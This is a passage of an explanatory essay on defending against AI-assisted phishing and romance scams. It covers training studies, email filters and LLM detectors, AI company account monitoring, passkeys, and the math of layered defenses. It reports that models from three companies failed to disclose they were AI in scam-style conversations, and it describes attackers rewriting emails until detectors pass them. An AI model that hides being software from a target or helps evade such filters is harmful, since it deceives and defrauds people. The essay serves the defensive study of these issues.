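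Other studies disagree about whether training works. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth and Dubniczky, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organizations for a year and found that successful attacks halved within six months. A fall over time is weaker evidence than a comparison with an untrained group, because the later emails may have been easier to spot. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that voluntary training after a click didn't help and may have made people more susceptible.

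Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, suggest how training could backfire. They analyzed 17 rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked in one round clicked in the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. But the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page also raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened after the first click. Pages that explained how to report a suspicious email largely avoided this effect.

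Czybik and colleagues recommend training that covers personalized phishing but consider technical controls more reliable. In their experiment, personalization raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points among comparable people. If training on personalized emails worked only as well as the San Diego training, it would offset less than half of that increase.

Personalization also weakens a defense that needs only one employee to report an attack. In the data that Hydari and colleagues analyzed, employees reported 5.6 percent of the fake emails. If 100 people receive the same email and each has a 5.6 percent chance of reporting it, someone will almost certainly do so, and the security team can delete the other 99 copies. If each person receives a different email, the team can't immediately use a report about one to find the rest. It can still find them if the attacker reuses a sender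 name or web address, as Czybik and colleagues did in their experiment.

### What filters catch

Email filters spare people most of these decisions, but they handle so much mail that even a tiny error rate matters. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that about 15,000 malicious emails could still get through if the filter were 99.9 percent effective.

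Romance-baiting is harder to filter. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that Meta, OpenAI and Google offer to software developers. Sending real scam conversations to outside companies would have been unethical, so the researchers had an LLM write 250 week-long conversations covering the stages before the scammer asks for money. The filters flagged 2.0, 18.8 and 1.6 percent of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as flagging an affectionate joke as harassment, so the researchers put the true detection rate at 0.0 percent.

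A flag raised for the wrong reason could still be useful if scams triggered it more often than honest conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 percent of scam conversations and only 0.4 percent of ordinary chats. But the scam conversations contained hundreds of messages and a lot of flirting, so a real courtship of the same length might have triggered the filter just as often.

Heiding and colleagues had much better results with phishing emails. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was, and it caught 97.25 percent of the phishing without flagging any legitimate email.

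These results are compatible, because a phisher has to request something right away, whereas a romance scammer's messages in the first weeks contain no requests and read like any other friendly chat. A phishing email also shows a sender's address, which Claude often gave as its reason for suspicion. Meta's filter caught 97.6 percent of invented tax scams, which use threats and urgent language. Another difference is that Claude was used to detect deception, whereas OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly detect abusive language. Gressel's test therefore doesn't show that an LLM would miss a romance scam if prompted to look for one.

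Newer studies have tried this. The detector in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) correctly classified 13 of 14 messages from the stage when the scammer comes back for more money, but that is late to detect a scam. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 11,573 real scams that people had reported and found that current models detect some warning signs but are poor at tracking how the manipulation develops from message to message.

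Gressel and colleagues suggest examining whole conversations for intimacy that grows quickly, followed by talk of money. But few companies can see both stages. Gangs move their targets to encrypted apps and hand them to senior staff before the investment begins, so the AI company may see only affectionate drafts and the bank only a transfer. Software on the target's phone could monitor everything, but she would have to let it read all her private messages.

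### False alarms

The 97.25 percent figure probably overstates how well Claude would do in a real inbox. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), shows that the researchers' own software had written about five sixths of the phishing emails. Claude caught only 81 percent of the ordinary phishing taken from public databases. The test also included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent.

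*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. When half of the emails were phishing, the models were right 88 to 95 percent of the time. In a more realistic mix, where one email in ten was phishing, GPT-4o with the simplest instructions caught every phishing email, but 24 percent of its warnings were false.

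Phishing may be much rarer in a real inbox. GPT-4o's result implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.5 percent of legitimate emails. If only one email in 1,000 were phishing, the same error rate would produce about 35 false alarms for every real attack, and people would soon ignore the warnings. The models did worse on emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4's false alarm rate rose from 2.4 to 24.1 percent.

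Checking the website that a link leads to has similar problems. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), a GPT model caught 93.86 percent of phishing sites and wrongly flagged 2.88 percent of harmless ones. At that rate, someone who visits 50 new harmless sites a week would get one or two false warnings a week. The model was also unsure about 22 percent of the harmless sites.

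How well a detector works also depends on which AI wrote the email. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared ten phishing detectors and found that nine did worse on AI-written text than on human-written text. On emails written by the model DeepSeek, one detector caught 7.4 percent and another 87.8 percent, but the two scored almost the same on a measure that also penalizes false alarms. Rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages in different ways changed how many the detectors caught. An attacker who can test emails against a filter could use software to keep rewriting them until they pass.

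All of these tests used existing messages. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes on them, but attackers can use better models too.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies can refuse harmful requests, close criminals' accounts and make their models disclose that they are AI. Refusals do little against phishing, since a request for a phishing email can look innocent, and Heiding and colleagues point out that stricter refusals would also block legitimate work. The models they tested never refused to research a target, but salespeople and journalists normally make such requests too.

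A company can learn more by watching an account over time. One affectionate message means little, but an account that drafts affectionate messages to hundreds of strangers is suspicious. OpenAI found the Cambodian scam network in its own users' activity, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Nobody knows how many similar accounts the companies missed. A ban also costs a criminal little if the account is easy to replace. If a new account costs $20 and lasts for 1,000 conversations, bans add 2 cents to the cost of each conversation.

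Disclosure would address the deception directly, because a target who learns that she is talking to software may stop trusting it. But Gressel and colleagues found that this safeguard failed completely in models from three leading companies. The companies could train their models to say they are software whenever someone sincerely asks, while still allowing role-play that both sides understand. A legal duty to disclose would give the companies a reason to do this training.

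But disclosure doesn't apply when a person sends the messages. If a scam worker uses ChatGPT to translate or polish his writing, he is still the one talking to the target, who may never communicate with the model directly.

None of these measures works on an open-weight model that attackers run themselves. Czybik and colleagues used only such models, and they expect attackers to do the same to avoid detection. AI companies therefore provide protection roughly to the extent that attackers get worse results from open models, and this protection shrinks as open models improve.

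### Logins that a fake site can't steal

A password works for anyone who has it, so its owner must never type it into a fake site. A passkey removes this risk. When a customer sets one up with her bank, her phone creates two long, linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key, sends the public key to the bank, and ties the pair to the bank's web address, so the passkey won't work on a fake site.

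When she logs in, the bank sends her browser a random number, called a challenge. The browser passes this to the phone together with the address of the site she is really visiting. The phone looks for a key that belongs to that address. If it finds one and she approves with her fingerprint or a PIN, it signs the challenge with the private key. The bank then checks the signature with the public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.

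Her account is still safe if she believes a phishing email and follows it to a copy of the bank's site. The copy has a different address, even if only one letter has changed, and her phone has no key for that address, so it signs nothing. The signed data also includes the address, so the real bank would reject a signature made for any other site. She can't tell a caller her private key because she never sees it. A thief can't reuse an old signature because the next login has a new challenge.

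A hardware key does the same job on a separate device. Codes sent by text message are weaker because she can type one into a fake site, and the thief can use it at once. A password manager offers some of the same protection because it fills in a password only at the correct address, but she can still copy the password out by hand. Ho and colleagues think hardware keys and password managers are probably a better use of money than training, though both can be awkward to use.

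*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) examines ways of attacking passkeys, which are based on the FIDO2 technical standard. In one, the attacker forwards a real challenge from the bank to the victim and gets her to sign it. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that such attacks take substantial effort and resources, and that passkeys largely resist phishing as claimed. If they are right, passkeys restore some of the effort per target that cheap AI labor removed.

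The weakest point may be account recovery after someone loses her phone. If the bank lets her back in after an email or a call to its help desk, a thief can try to get in the same way by pretending to be her. Many sites also keep the password as a second way to log in, and a fake site can still steal it. Some passkeys sync between devices through an online account, so a thief who takes over that account may get them too.

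A passkey also can't protect people from what they do after logging in. A bookkeeper who believes a false invoice will log in to the real bank and pay it. A firm can reduce this risk by requiring staff to confirm every change of bank details by calling a number they already have. This works even if the bookkeeper suspects nothing, as long as she always follows the rule. For attacks on a computer network, Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each account access only to what its owner needs, so that one careless click does less damage.

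### Why there is no passkey for affection

A passkey works because the phone only has to check whether this is the site where the user registered, not whether the site is honest. A new friend has no earlier registration to check against. A signature on every message would prove only that the same person wrote them all, which may well be true of a scammer.

Proof that the friend is human wouldn't show that he is honest either, since thousands of humans work in scam compounds. The target needs to know whether he will later try to take her money, and she can't learn that from a signature. Verified identities would help somewhat by making him easier to trace, but people have also defrauded others under their real names.

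Existing relationships are easier to protect. A woman who gets a message saying a friend is stranded in London can call the friend's usual number or ask for a word they agreed on earlier. Either check protects her against someone posing as her friend, but not against an attacker who starts a new friendship with her.

Persuasion is even harder to guard against. An extremist's argument has the same effect whether or not he gives his real name, and a rule that blocked persuasive messages would also block preachers and political campaigners. The remaining protections either make it harder to reach the target or act on what the target does next, such as sending money or buying a weapon.

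### How layers offset volume

No single protection stops everything, so defenders combine several. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well this works against a large number of attempts. Suppose an attack has to pass n layers of defense and has a probability p of passing each one. If the layers are independent, a single try succeeds with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N different tries succeeds is

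1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

The table shows this chance when each layer lets through 10 percent of attacks.

| Number of tries | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

Each extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. This is encouraging for defenders, because a hundredfold increase requires only two more layers of the same quality.

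The calculation assumes that each attempt is different. Mass attacks have usually repeated the same trick, so against any one target they tend to all succeed or all fail. If 100 identical emails must pass two layers of protection, the chance that they succeed is 1 percent, the same as for one email. Software that makes each attempt different could raise the risk from 1 to 63 percent without sending any more emails.

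### When layers fail together

The assumption that the layers are independent is harder to defend. An email filter, an employee and an AI company's monitoring all look for signs of deception, so a message that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. Chen and colleagues found that AI-written emails that got past one of the better detectors were much less likely to contain urgent language or requests to log in. Training courses often teach employees to look for the same signs.

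Suppose one message in 20 is so ordinary that it passes each layer 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass just under 6 percent of the time. Each layer still lets through 10 percent of messages on average. But the chance that at least one of 100 messages gets past four layers is about 96 percent instead of 1 percent, because an ordinary message that passes one layer will usually pass the others too.

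Replacing one of the four layers with a different kind of protection helps a lot. If the attacker needs to log in to an account, and a passkey stops 90 percent of attempts however convincing the message is, the chance of success falls from 96 to 31 percent. Adding a fifth layer that checks for the same signs would lower it only to about 95 percent.

Attackers can also learn from their failures. Lohn considers an attacker who, once past a layer, can always get past it again. If four layers each stop 90 percent of attempts, he fails an average of 36 times before getting through them all. With 100 attempts, he succeeds about 99 percent of the time. The defender's best chance is to notice the failed attempts and repair the layers the attacker has already beaten.

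Lohn is too optimistic about how well this works. In his example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers, an attacker needs about 20 tries to beat each layer, and the defender notices 5 percent of tries. He puts the chance that anyone gets through unnoticed at under 5 percent. But he assumes that every attacker needs the average number of tries. Some will get lucky and need far fewer, which makes them the most likely to escape notice. Allowing for luck raises the chance to about 99 percent. Seven more layers would bring it back down to about 4 percent, so his broader point still holds that a few extra layers can offset a great many attackers.

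Romance-baiting is harder to defend against because most of the available protections examine the same friendly conversation. A payment delay depends less on that conversation, since it applies however charming the messages are, but a victim who still trusts the scammer may send the money as soon as the delay ends.
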